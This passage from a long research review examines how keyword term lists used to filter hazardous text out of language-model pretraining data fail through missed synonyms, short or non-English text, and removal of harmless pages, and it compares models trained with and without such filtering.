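To find what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron took random samples from parts of the archive that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 scored requests, recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. These recall figures are upper limits, because the samples covered only part of the archive. Precision averaged 79%. The lawyers had seen only the retrieved documents, most of which were relevant, so they had little reason to suspect that the searches had missed about four out of five relevant documents.

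For one request about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the names of people and places, but many documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". Critics tended to write "accident", while people who might be to blame preferred vaguer words. The minutes of one meeting about it opened with "We all know why we're here". Other relevant documents described only the technical cause, or the situation before the accident.

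For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that retrieved relevant documents. They also found five names for a single piece of engineering, including "wire warp" and "Roman circle method". There may have been more, because they ran out of time after more than 40 hours of searching.

*STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later revealed that the lawsuit was about the construction of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system. IBM had claimed that its internal studies showed recall of 80% to 90%. In a reply to the original study, Salton (1986) said that STAIRS was typical of the automatic search systems then in use. If so, the low recall was not unique to IBM's product.

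*Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) cites professional guidance that keyword searches work well for finding a particular person or date, where the wording is predictable. According to the same guidance, keyword searches for a broad subject tend to return too much irrelevant material and still miss relevant documents.

The 20% figure does not predict how a hazard list will perform, because the paralegals' searches were narrower. They needed few enough results for a lawyer to read, so they often required four or five terms to appear together. The Deep Ignorance list flags any page that contains at least two of its 6,178 terms, with a precision of about 11% on the web. Some other studies of full-text search have found high recall and low precision, the opposite of Blair and Maron's result, so both measures depend heavily on how broad the search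 is.

The pattern of the misses is more relevant. Whether a document contained the word "accident" depended partly on who wrote it. A list drawn from scientific papers is likely to have a similar problem and to miss mostly pages by people who don't write like scientists.

### Thinking of the terms

People who write a list by hand also have to recall words that they would recognise if they saw them. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, tested this on 43 people, most of them politics students at a selective college. The researchers described a set of 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare" and asked for keywords that would pick out the posts about Obamacare, the American health insurance law. Participants could look at a sample of the posts first.

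The median participant listed eight words. The group produced 149 different words, but 66% of them appeared on only one person's list. In a second task, about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, the median was seven words, and 59% of the different words appeared on only one person's list. No two participants wrote the same list.

Almost all of the words were obviously relevant once someone suggested them. King and colleagues link this to psychological experiments in which seeing several words from a set makes the rest harder to recall. They recommend that a program suggest words from the text and a person accept or reject each one.

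O'Brien and colleagues similarly had a language model pick terms out of 15,231 papers, which should give much better coverage than asking a few experts to list terms from memory. The resulting list still can't include a word that none of the papers contains, such as a nickname that people use only on forums.

A developer could look for such words by running a classifier on a sample of pages that passed the list, then checking which words are unusually common in the pages it flags. King and colleagues built a related program that trains classifiers to recognise a topic and uses their mistakes to suggest new keywords.

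### Names, formulas and scanning errors

Technical writing has more standard names than everyday speech, but it often has several standards at once. Baking soda is a harmless example. Suppose a list contains only its chemical name, "sodium bicarbonate":

| Wording in the document | Why the entry does not match |
|---|---|
| baking soda | Everyday name |
| bicarb | Abbreviation |
| sodium hydrogen carbonate | Another chemical name |
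| NaHCO₃ | Formula |
| 144-55-8 | Number in a chemical registry |
| sodiurn bicarbonate | Scanning error, with "rn" in place of "m" |

A developer can add all of these, but some short forms can match ordinary words. The formula for nitric oxide is NO, which becomes the word "no" when a program converts text to lower case. A careful developer would leave it out, even though the filter would then miss some text that uses the formula.

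The published sample of the Deep Ignorance list has similar inconsistencies. "Importin alpha1" has the Greek letter spelled out, while "α-myosin heavy chain promoter" has the symbol. "Interleukin 1β", the name of an immune signalling protein, won't match the abbreviation "IL-1β", or even "interleukin-1β" with a hyphen. The other forms may well be on the full list, since the sample shows only 100 terms and the source papers had many authors, who write names differently. A long paper that uses an unlisted form of one name will probably contain two other listed terms anyway.

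Term lists miss misspelled words just as they miss unlisted names. Blair and Maron found relevant documents that their searches had missed because the writer had typed "guage" for "gauge" or "flatening" for "flattening".

However carefully a term list is built, it will miss names coined afterward. King and colleagues give the example of #BostonBombings, a hashtag many people used to follow news of the Boston bombing. People in the city later switched to #BostonStrong and people elsewhere to #PrayForBoston, so anyone still searching for the first tag missed much of the conversation. Scientists also name new strains, products and methods every year, so a developer who reuses an old list on a new crawl should expect the list's recall to fall.

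Converting scanned documents to text introduces errors. Oard and colleagues describe a test collection of 6.9 million documents from tobacco lawsuits, which optical character recognition (OCR) software had converted from page images. The software's mistakes produced so many spurious words that some research teams could not use standard word indexes. An earlier experiment with simulated scanning errors had found a smaller effect.

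Scanning errors should matter little for a long paper that repeats its main terms, and more for a short one that uses each term once. As a rough calculation, if the software misreads one character in 100, independently, a 25-character term survives intact 78% of the time. If the term appears three times, at least one copy survives 99% of the time. Scanning errors mostly affect old journals and books, since authors typed most web pages directly.

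### Short text

A short hazardous passage may contain only one listed term, so a filter that removes text only when it finds two will keep it. Blair and Maron calculated how requiring two particular words affects a search. If 70% of relevant documents contain the first word and 60% contain the second, and the two are independent, only 42% contain both. If the searcher thinks of the first word 60% of the time and the second 50% of the time, the chance of finding a given relevant document falls to about 13%.

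The Deep Ignorance rule is much less strict, because any two listed terms will do. Its effect on short text can still be large. Suppose technical writing on a hazardous subject averages 20 hits per 1,000 words, and an explanation in plain language averages four. Both figures are invented. The Poisson formula used earlier for accidental matches then gives the share of hazardous documents that the program flags:

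| Length | Technical, two hits needed | Plain, two hits needed | Plain, one hit enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 26% | 2% | 18% |
| 100 words | 59% | 6% | 33% |
| 200 words | 91% | 19% | 55% |
| 500 words | Over 99% | 59% | 86% |
| 1,000 words | Over 99% | 91% | 98% |

On these assumptions, the list catches nearly every long technical document but misses most short ones written in plain language. Short length and plain language also compound each other, because a writer who avoids jargon needs more text to use two listed terms by chance.

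Document length varies widely between sources. O'Brien and colleagues report token and document counts for each part of their annealing data. These counts imply averages of about 1,220 tokens for a web page, 370 for a document from their collection of scientific papers, and 290 for an example from Flan, a collection of instructions and answers. They applied the same two-term rule to all three.

A developer using two-stage filtering could instead send any document below a certain length to the classifier if it contains even one listed term. The classifier would process more short documents, but these take little compute.

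### Other languages

A list of English words will match very little on a Russian or Japanese page. Scientists writing in other languages often keep species names in Latin letters, gene codes and formulas, so an English list may catch some of their research papers but miss popular articles on the same subject.

Translating the list helps less than it might seem to, because a finished term list gives the translator no context for ambiguous words. In Spanish, a laboratory culture is a "cultivo", while "cultura" means culture in the sense of art and customs. A translator who sees only "culture" could easily choose the wrong one.

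Many languages also change the form of a word according to its role in the sentence. The Finnish for "bread" is "leipä", but "of the bread" is "leivän". A whole-word search for "leipä" misses "leivän", and so does a substring search, because the "p" in the middle of the word becomes a "v". A developer can list every form, or use software that reduces words to their dictionary form if such software exists for the language.

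Chinese has almost no such endings, but it also has no spaces between words. A pattern that requires a word edge on both sides of a term will usually find it only next to punctuation. Substring matching avoids those misses but can produce false matches from characters in neighbouring words. For example, the Chinese for "study the origin of life" (研究生命起源) contains the word for "graduate student" (研究生).

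Published tests give little evidence of how much hazardous text gets through for these reasons. O'Brien and colleagues used an English web corpus, so their recall figures don't measure this. Their annealing data did include some translation exercises from Flan, and they suspected that these caused false positives because they had trained their classifier only on English. A developer who translates the term list will therefore need a second stage that works in the same languages.

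Audits of multilingual corpora don't fill the gap. The OSCAR check described earlier tested a list of pornographic domains, and a domain matches the same way whatever the page's language.

A filter built from English sentences may be less likely to remove text in other languages. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote short English sentences expressing racist and other hateful views, then used a language model to estimate how likely each sentence was to follow a given document. Documents with high scores were candidates for removal. Eleven people labelled samples, and text that was unreadable or not in English made up 5.88% of the documents the filter would keep and 1.55% of those it would remove.

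The difference is consistent with such a filter passing foreign text by default. It doesn't show that the foreign text was harmful, because the labellers marked it as "unknown" and did not assess it further. The filter also wasn't a term list, although a list of English words should do at least as badly on other languages.

### Looking for harm in text that filters passed

Searching again by a different method can find text that the first search missed. In legal search tests run by NIST, the American standards agency, different methods tended to find different documents. In NIST's *Proceedings* for 2007, Arampatzis and colleagues compared searches for exact combinations of words with looser searches that ranked documents by similarity. The two seemed to find different relevant documents, and combining them raised recall. Tomlinson (2009), in *Experiments with the Negotiated Boolean Queries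 of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*, also found a statistically significant gain from merging the two kinds of result. Ngo and colleagues likewise report that their model-based filter removed text that a word list had let through.

The June 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues applies this idea to pretraining filters on a large scale. Three guardrail models checked 257,210 English sentences that had passed four filters, and each flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. Indiscriminate weapons accounted for 6.7% of Llama-Guard's unsafe verdicts, which works out to between about 260 and 720 sentences.

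These sentences are poor evidence about weapons lists, because the four filters targeted slurs, sexual words and abusive language, not explosives. They also did not target intellectual property or privacy, which together accounted for about 69% of Llama-Guard's unsafe verdicts.

MD-Judge, another of the guardrails, provides a fairer test of what the filters miss on the subjects they target. It placed 2,948 of the sentences in a category covering toxicity and the portrayal of social groups, which three of the filters were meant to address. If even half of those classifications were right, these filters missed well over a thousand relevant sentences.

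There is good reason to doubt that half were right, since the audit's two annotators would have kept about nine in ten of the guardrail-flagged sentences they read. All three guardrails flagged one partisan complaint about immigration and voting that no filter had flagged, but the annotators recommended keeping it as a political viewpoint. The guardrails also disagreed with one another. Llama-Guard's agreement score was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

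The annotators were linguistics students, who are reasonable judges of insults but not of whether a sentence would help someone build a weapon. The sentences were also unusual because Stranisci and colleagues selected them for a study of gender and regional origin, and drew them from the same pool of documents as the sentences that the filters had flagged. A rule like C4's, which deletes a whole page for one bad word, would have removed many of them too.

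A similar audit of a weapons list would need a checker that doesn't depend on the same vocabulary. A checker that reacts mainly to the listed words will miss many of the same passages as the list, which makes recall look better than it is. Two of the three guardrails agreed with the C4 bad-words list at roughly 0.50 on the same scale, about half the maximum possible agreement, and much less with the other filters.

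### When rewritten text keeps its terms

The high recall on rewritten papers is the main evidence that paraphrase may not matter much for technical hazards. However, O'Brien and colleagues told the model to "keep all technical terminology" when it turned a paper into an article or a lecture. For exams, they asked it to test technical knowledge likely to be unique to the paper. The result shows that the list can cope with a change of format and tone, but the vocabulary stayed the same, largely because of these instructions.

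This may still be a realistic test for the text that matters most. It is hard to explain a laboratory method precisely without naming the organism, equipment or chemicals, and a page without those names may not teach a model much. Biologists also have naming rules, whereas the people in Blair and Maron's archive could call an accident whatever they liked. A long, detailed account would probably contain two listed terms even if the writer tried to keep it simple.

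However, the engineers in that archive wrote technical text too, and they used five names for one system. A model can also learn a method from many partial explanations, even if none contains its full vocabulary. The evidence therefore suggests high recall on long, technical English documents, but recall on short or informal ones is largely unknown.

A developer could use harmless text to measure how much a term list's recall falls when nobody tells writers to keep the terminology. The developer would build a list from research papers on the chemistry of baking, using the same method as the Deep Ignorance list. Bakers and food scientists who had not seen the list would then explain the same chemistry in their own words, as forum replies, recipes and lessons for children. The developer would run the list on these explanations and compare recall by length and type of author.

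## Harmless text that term lists remove

Term lists remove harmless text because people use the same words for many different reasons. The word "anthrax" appears in advice to farmers with dead cattle, hospital guidance on antibiotics, histories of the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, and concert listings for the heavy metal band Anthrax. A filter that only looks for the word removes all of these.

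Requiring several listed terms helps with the concert listings but not the hospital guidance. Doctors, vaccine researchers and defence planners have to describe a disease or a weapon in detail to protect people from it, so their pages contain many listed terms. This is largely why, in one test, the Deep Ignorance list flagged about 53% of the harmless documents, most of which were about biology.

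### What the Deep Ignorance filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues printed two randomly chosen deletions from each of six sources in their annealing data:

| Source | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Whether infections cause Crohn's disease | Small RNA molecules in hepatitis B patients |
| Web pages | Immune cells and lung transplant rejection | Oil prices during a Covid wave |
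| Wikipedia | A basketball tournament cancelled in the pandemic | Combination antibiotics |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | Errors in single-cell gene sequencing | Protecting software from reverse engineering |
| Flan (instructions and answers) | French translation exercises, one on drought monitoring | A news article on deadly viruses, to summarise |
| Camel (science questions and answers) | Protein levels in prostate cancer | Modifying amoxicillin to treat resistant bacteria |

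Four of the twelve are not about biology at all, and none resembles instructions for a weapon.

Both stages of a two-stage filter had flagged all of these documents, so the term list was not the only cause of their removal. The classifier used the lower of two thresholds, 0.0105, so the filter deleted even documents that the classifier scored as 98% likely to be harmless. The shares removed at the two thresholds imply that the classifier scored about 59% of the deleted documents below 0.5, meaning they were more likely harmless than hazardous.

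The 100 published terms from the list don't explain the stranger cases. None of them appears in the software question, so outsiders can't tell which entries flagged it. The basketball article probably matched because it mentions the pandemic. O'Brien and colleagues found that non-technical pages about the pandemic were a frequent source of errors, despite the instruction to leave out words that Covid had made common.

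Scientific papers made up the vast majority of the deleted documents. The list flagged about 8.3 million of the 89 million annealing documents. If it flagged web pages at the same rate as in pretraining, about 1.7 million of the flagged documents were web pages. That would leave at most 6.6 million flagged papers, or about a fifth of the 31.1 million in the collection.

Some of that loss was intentional, because the proxy documents are biomedical papers, but the researchers thought most of the StackExchange deletions were mistakes. They used a broad standard, counting the deletion of Wikipedia pages on drugs and antimicrobial resistance as correct. They call this a modest qualitative study, and two documents per source are too few to estimate an error rate.

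### One flag in nine

On web pages, the classifier agreed with about 11% of the list's flags at a threshold of 0.5, as calculated earlier. If the classifier was right, about 89% of the flags were wrong.

Deleting every page the list flagged would then have removed about 30.7 million harmless pages along with 3.9 million hazardous ones. If the harmless pages were of average length, they contained about 37 billion tokens, ten times as many as all the Wikipedia articles in the annealing data.

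The estimate depends on the classifier's accuracy. If half of the flags it upheld were on harmless pages, only one flag in 18 was correct. If it wrongly cleared some hazardous pages, more than one in nine was correct. The proportion also depends on the corpus. In the annealing data, which contains far more science, the classifier upheld about one flag in five at the same threshold.

The term list removed over 8% of the training data and had a more favourable precision of 44% on a test set in which more than a third of the documents were hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) mistakenly attributes both numbers to a classifier. If the list were also 44% precise on the web, hazardous pages would make up at least 3.7% of the corpus, about four times as many as the classifier found.

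Wrongly removed text can do further damage if a developer reuses it. *DETER* describes training a model to perform badly on text about an unwanted subject, which makes the knowledge harder to restore later. If the removed text used for this training includes harmless pages, the model is trained to perform badly on them too.

### What the C4 list removed

The C4 bad-words list is public, so outsiders have been able to study its errors in more detail. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, built the C4 corpus with and without the rule that deletes any page containing a listed word:

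| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 395 million | 198 billion |
| With the rule | 365 million | 156 billion |

The rule removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. This fits the earlier calculation about accidental matches, since a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word. A developer who reported only the share of documents removed would greatly understate how much text was lost.

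Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, holding 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The list therefore removed much more than pornography, though the other 69% of deletions weren't necessarily all mistakes, since a page about politics can also be abusive.

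The researchers also searched for 22 kinds of words about identity, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Words for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with deletion. Most of the deleted pages they sampled were the kind of material the list was meant to catch, but they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

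Their best-known result concerns dialects. They used a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to estimate which variety of English each page most resembled:

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Only about 256,000 pages in the final corpus, or 0.07%, resembled African American English. The rule removed 42% of such pages, so there would have been about 440,000 before filtering.

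Part of the difference in removal rates between dialects may come from the method. If a listed word was more common in tweets from African American neighbourhoods, the model would be more likely to assign a page containing it to that dialect, and the blocklist would always remove that page. The model was also trained on tweets, which differ from most web pages. These problems make the exact rates doubtful, though they probably don't explain a sevenfold gap. Dodge and colleagues recommend not using blocklists to build web corpora.

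### Whose names disappear

Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 web pages each and matched the names of well-known people in them to Wikidata, a public database that records people's sex and origin. They then measured the share of these mentions that seven filters would remove. "Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

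| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 bad-words list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase slur list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
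| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The C4 list removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men. The two similarity filters removed far more text overall and affected mentions of men more.

Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, so some of the gap between the sexes comes from text the list was meant to remove. The slur list's entry for "married to" is less defensible. It was among that list's five most frequent matches, but the phrase is common in ordinary biographies. It may explain some of the losses among women if writers mention marriage more often when describing women than men.

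Filtering with the C4 list had little effect on the corpus as a whole, lowering women's share of the mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. C4's own rule would have a larger effect because it removes whole pages, while the test removed only sentences.

None of these audits covered a weapons list, which would probably affect different people. The published Deep Ignorance terms include "elvitegravir", an HIV drug, and "microcephaly", a condition in which babies are born with unusually small heads. A forum for HIV patients or for parents of disabled children could easily contain two listed terms. A developer could measure how often the list flags patient forums, or news from countries with recent epidemics.

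### Rates among text that was already flagged

The June 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues gives the most critical assessment of current filters. Its two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the four filters flagged. The sample favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are more likely to be borderline, so this figure isn't the error rate for everything the filters remove. The annotators agreed with each other 85% of the time.

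The audit also reports that the C4 list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, counting only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The other three filters flagged between 0.2% and 8.1% of the same sentences. Because Stranisci and colleagues left out sentences that no filter flagged, the 99.3% figure doesn't measure how much of all text about Central Americans the list removes.

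Such rates can mislead. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters flag 10 sentences about the first group, and the C4 list flags all 10. The filters flag 100 sentences about the second group, and the list flags 50 of them. The list's rate is 100% for the first group and 50% for the second, but it removes five times as many sentences about the second.

The three guardrail models flagged 66% to 99% of the Central American sentences. This suggests that many were sexual, perhaps advertisements that mention a nationality, but the audit includes no examples from this group. The same problem affects its comparisons of women with men and of transgender with cisgender people.

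The figures are also inconsistent. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100%. For cisgender people they add up to 77%, so the rates can't all come from the set of sentences described. The audit is good evidence that filters and human readers often disagree, but weak evidence about which groups lose the most text.

### Changing the rule

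The simplest remedy is to require more hits before flagging a document. This would probably spare the basketball article, which mentions the pandemic only in passing, but hospital guidance full of disease names would still be flagged. The filter would also miss more hazardous text, mainly text in plain language. In the earlier example of invented 500-word documents, raising the threshold from two hits to five would reduce recall from over 99% to 97% on technical text and from 59% to 5% on plain-language text.

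Context rules consider the words near a listed term. A developer could ignore the name of a disease when "symptoms" or "vaccination" appears in the same sentence, or count it only when a laboratory term appears there. These rules work well for predictable cases, such as distinguishing a computer virus from a biological one. But a paper on making a vaccine may describe how to grow or modify the virus, so an exemption for vaccines would let some hazardous text through.

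A list of allowed sources exempts trusted sites from the filter. It could keep the oil-price report and the basketball article at little risk, since sports and financial news rarely explains laboratory methods. It would be much less useful for medicine, because the same journals publish both harmless research and the papers a developer wants to exclude. The developer could exempt only part of a site, such as the programming section of StackExchange.

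### Reviewing and replacing documents

A second-stage classifier usually restores far more text than any of these changes. The classifier used by O'Brien and colleagues restored about eight in nine of the web pages that the list had flagged when the threshold was 0.5, but only 47% of the flagged annealing documents with the lenient threshold. The developer still has to choose how much harmless text to lose to catch a few more hazardous documents.

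A classifier can also repeat the list's mistakes if it learns to associate disease names with danger. Training it on more harmless text that contains many listed terms, such as pandemic news and patient leaflets, should help. The annealing samples suggest which examples were missing.

Developers can also replace what they delete. In their two-stage setup, O'Brien and colleagues replaced deleted documents with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the proportion of scientific text similar. This restores the quantity of science but not necessarily the lost subjects. If the filter deletes most pages about Ebola, approved papers on plant genetics won't teach the model how the disease spreads. If a lost subject matters, a developer could commission or select safe material on it, such as public-health guidance that experts have checked.

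### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford remove only the tokens that a classifier labels as part of the unwanted subject (medicine, in their experiments), rather than deleting a whole document because of one passage.

They tested two versions. In the first, called loss masking, the model can read the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the second, the program also replaces each of those tokens with a marker, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps the sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from reading the medical words. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

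A term list would be a poor way to choose which tokens to remove. Rathi and Radford point out that "virus" may refer to biology or computer security, depending on context. They also wanted to remove whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", but a term list would remove only "catheter".

The researchers obtained training labels from the internal activity of an existing language model. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits this activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They identified 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They then added neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, repeating this step until no more tokens qualified. They trained a much smaller classifier on these labels because running the original model over a whole corpus would have taken too much compute.

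The filtering was meant to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. For the same loss of ability to predict medical text, token filtering harmed the prediction of biology text less than document filtering did. The models had 521 million parameters and were trained on data from which between 3% and 50% of the tokens had been removed. More aggressive filtering still made them worse on everything.

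Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked only slightly less well than those trained on labels for single tokens. This matters for weapons knowledge because experts could label passages much faster than tokens. The best classifier still disagreed with the feature-based labels on 11% of tokens, and even small increases in the error rate made filtering noticeably less effective.

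*Bergson* (2026) provides some evidence that the knowledge useful for answering biosecurity questions is concentrated in particular tokens. The researchers fine-tuned the strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model on a mixture that was 85% WMDP proxy papers, then estimated how much each token contributed to its performance on those questions. Removing tokens based on these estimates raised the model's error measure by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing tokens at random. The experiment did not test how much harmless knowledge survived, and it used fine-tuning on a small dataset rather than pretraining.

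Token filtering could also follow a term list. The list would select documents, and a token classifier would remove only their hazardous passages. The oil-price article might then lose a few words about the virus but keep everything about oil. Hazardous passages in documents that the list missed would remain.

Another approach leaves the text in place. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes training methods that direct knowledge from flagged documents into a designated part of the model, which the developer then removes. Some knowledge from hazardous documents that the filter missed also ends up there. With these methods, a developer might be able to flag fewer documents, since missing a hazardous one would do less harm.

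### The censorship objection

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that filtering and other safety techniques work equally well for political censorship. Keyword and domain rules work well for removing particular facts or historical events, while removing a general viewpoint usually requires a classifier. They consider pretraining filters the most thorough safety technique but also the hardest to misuse, because the censor needs access to the whole training process and a great deal of computing power.

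A 2024 *Financial Times* report said that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information from training data and compile keywords for political offences such as inciting the subversion of state power. In other studies, Western models withheld information when questioned in Simplified Chinese, apparently because censorship had already shaped the public text they were trained on. Removing text from the web can therefore affect models whose developers never intended to censor anything.

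One reply is that a published word list is easy to inspect. Anyone can search it for the name of a massacre or a banned party, which is much harder to do with a classifier's weights. Dodge and colleagues could carry out their audit because the C4 list was public and they could rebuild the corpus without applying it.

This reply works less well for weapons lists, which developers have good reason to keep secret. Publishing a sample is only a partial check, because if someone added 60 political terms to a list of 6,178, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them more than a third of the time. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers don't publish even their ordinary filters.

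Ball and Hackemann propose giving independent auditors access to the data and methods. For a secret term list, an auditor could read every entry and run the list on a standard collection of political news and history. The developer could then publish the share of each topic that the list flags, much as Stranisci and colleagues recommend for identity groups. This would also reveal accidental losses, such as the removal of most reporting on a government's gas attacks by a chemical-weapons list.

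Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that audits can't restrain a government that wants the censorship. They therefore also call for tests that can detect what information a model is missing using only the model's answers, and for enough competing models that users have an alternative. They don't want safety research to stop, and they note the counterargument that governments already have other means of censorship, including banning foreign models.

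## Models trained on filtered text

The most direct way to judge a filter is to train two models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and compare their knowledge of the hazardous subject. This is expensive, so few researchers do it. *Alignment Pretraining* puts the cost of training one 6.9-billion-parameter model at about $35,000, and O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000.

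### Five versions of one model

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model of this size on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing. They report results for five combinations of filters. "List only" means single-stage filtering. The two-stage versions used the lower classifier threshold of 0.0105.

| Pretraining | Annealing | Proxy knowledge: multiple choice | Proxy knowledge: fill-in | Proxy knowledge: average | General knowledge: average |
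|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| List only | List only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| List only | Two-stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 57.88% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| Two-stage | List only | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% | 56.22% |

The proxy questions come from the biology part of WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model scored 14.7 points above chance, and the list-only model scored 4.9 points above it. By this measure, the list alone reduced proxy knowledge by about 67%, and two-stage filtering throughout reduced it by about 62%.

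The averages combine two kinds of question on which the filtered models scored very differently. In the multiple-choice version, the model is given all four answers and picks a letter. In the fill-in version, it is given only the question, and a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts for length, and counts the most likely answer as the model's choice. All four filtered models scored within two points of chance on the fill-in questions, but 9 to 12 points above chance on multiple choice.

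Guessing probably explains part of that difference. Three larger models answered 50% to 55% of the full test correctly from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three got right this way, which left 868. By subtraction, the three models would still have guessed 27% to 34% of those correctly. The filtered models scored 34% to 37%, so some of their apparent knowledge may be skill at spotting a plausible answer. The rest could come from ordinary biology that the filters left in.

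Filtering might also have lowered the scores by removing exam-style text, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the researchers further trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the proxy questions, and the filtered model remained well behind.

The size of the drop depends partly on how much the unfiltered model knew. O'Brien and colleagues put more science than usual into the annealing text so that the model would have proxy knowledge to lose. A developer whose corpus contains less science might see a smaller drop.

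The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on proxy papers better than models with post-training safeguards did, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

### Differences too small to rank

The proxy scores of the list-only model and the model with two-stage filtering throughout differ by only 0.6 points, which is too little to show that either method is better. With this many questions, the average has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about one point. Giving both models the same questions cancels some of that error, but training from random weights adds more, since two runs with the same settings produce slightly different models. O'Brien and colleagues report one model for each combination, so their results can't show how large this variation is.

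The list-only model also has two reported scores on the 868 multiple-choice questions, 35.37% in one place and 34.68% in another. This 0.69-point difference is larger than the 0.6-point gap. The drop of roughly nine points from filtering is much harder to dismiss because it appears in all four filtered models.

The general scores vary more, mostly because of one of the four benchmarks, LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The unfiltered and list-only models both scored about 47%, while the two models with two-stage annealing scored 52% and 54%. Removing virology papers is unlikely to make a model better at this task. LAMBADA scores also improved sharply after the extra multiple-choice training, so they seem sensitive to small changes in the training text. Without LAMBADA, the averages are 59.0% for the unfiltered model, 58.3% for list-only filtering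 and 59.2% for two-stage filtering throughout.

The results suggest that both methods removed about the same amount of proxy knowledge, with little loss of general ability. This favours two-stage filtering, which deletes less text. In annealing, the classifier returned nearly half of the flagged documents to the training data, and the models that trained on them did not score detectably higher on the proxy questions.

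One possible exception is the set of 405 questions that other models could guess. On these, the list-only model scored 49%, the model with list-only pretraining and two-stage annealing scored 57%, and the unfiltered model scored 73%. The eight-point gap between the first two is about twice the standard error, so it may be real. The returned biology papers may have helped the model pick answers that sounded right, without necessarily adding to its knowledge of the hazardous topics.

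### What the five models leave out

The same term list screened the data for all four filtered models in both stages of training, and no classifier checked every document. If the list missed hazardous pages, all four models trained on them, so the comparison can't show how much checking every document with a classifier would have helped.

The fill-in scores still provide some indirect evidence about the list's recall on web pages, which the labelled test could not measure. These models did not learn enough from the text the list missed to answer the fill-in questions. However, the questions come from the same collection of papers that supplied the list's terms, so the list should be unusually good at removing the answers. Hazardous knowledge from outside that collection might have remained in the training text without affecting the score.

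The available evidence suggests that larger models don't learn more from the few unwanted pages that remain after filtering. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and they filtered with classifiers, not a term list.

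It is also impossible to tell whether filtering mattered more in pretraining or in annealing, because no model in the table had filtering in only one of them. Annealing used a tenth as many tokens as pretraining, but its tokens contained much more science.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained and released a model using two-stage filtering with the higher classifier threshold of 0.5, but did not include it in their results table. This filtering removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the list alone. Anyone with enough computing power to run the model could test it on the proxy questions. If it also scored about 30%, then nearly nine in ten of the list's pretraining deletions were unnecessary for this purpose. If it scored much higher, then some of the text that the classifier rated as probably harmless was teaching the model proxy knowledge.

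### What replaces the deleted text

Filtering shrinks a corpus, so a model trained on the filtered version would see less text unless the developer replaced what was removed. The choice of replacement text affects what the model learns and what a comparison with a model trained on the original corpus measures.

| Experiment | How the researchers made up the lost text |
|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance, list only | Training for slightly more than one pass over the remaining text |
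| Deep Ignorance, two-stage annealing | Documents that the list flagged but the classifier approved |
| Chen and colleagues | Other documents from a larger pool |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Random repeats of documents that the list passed |

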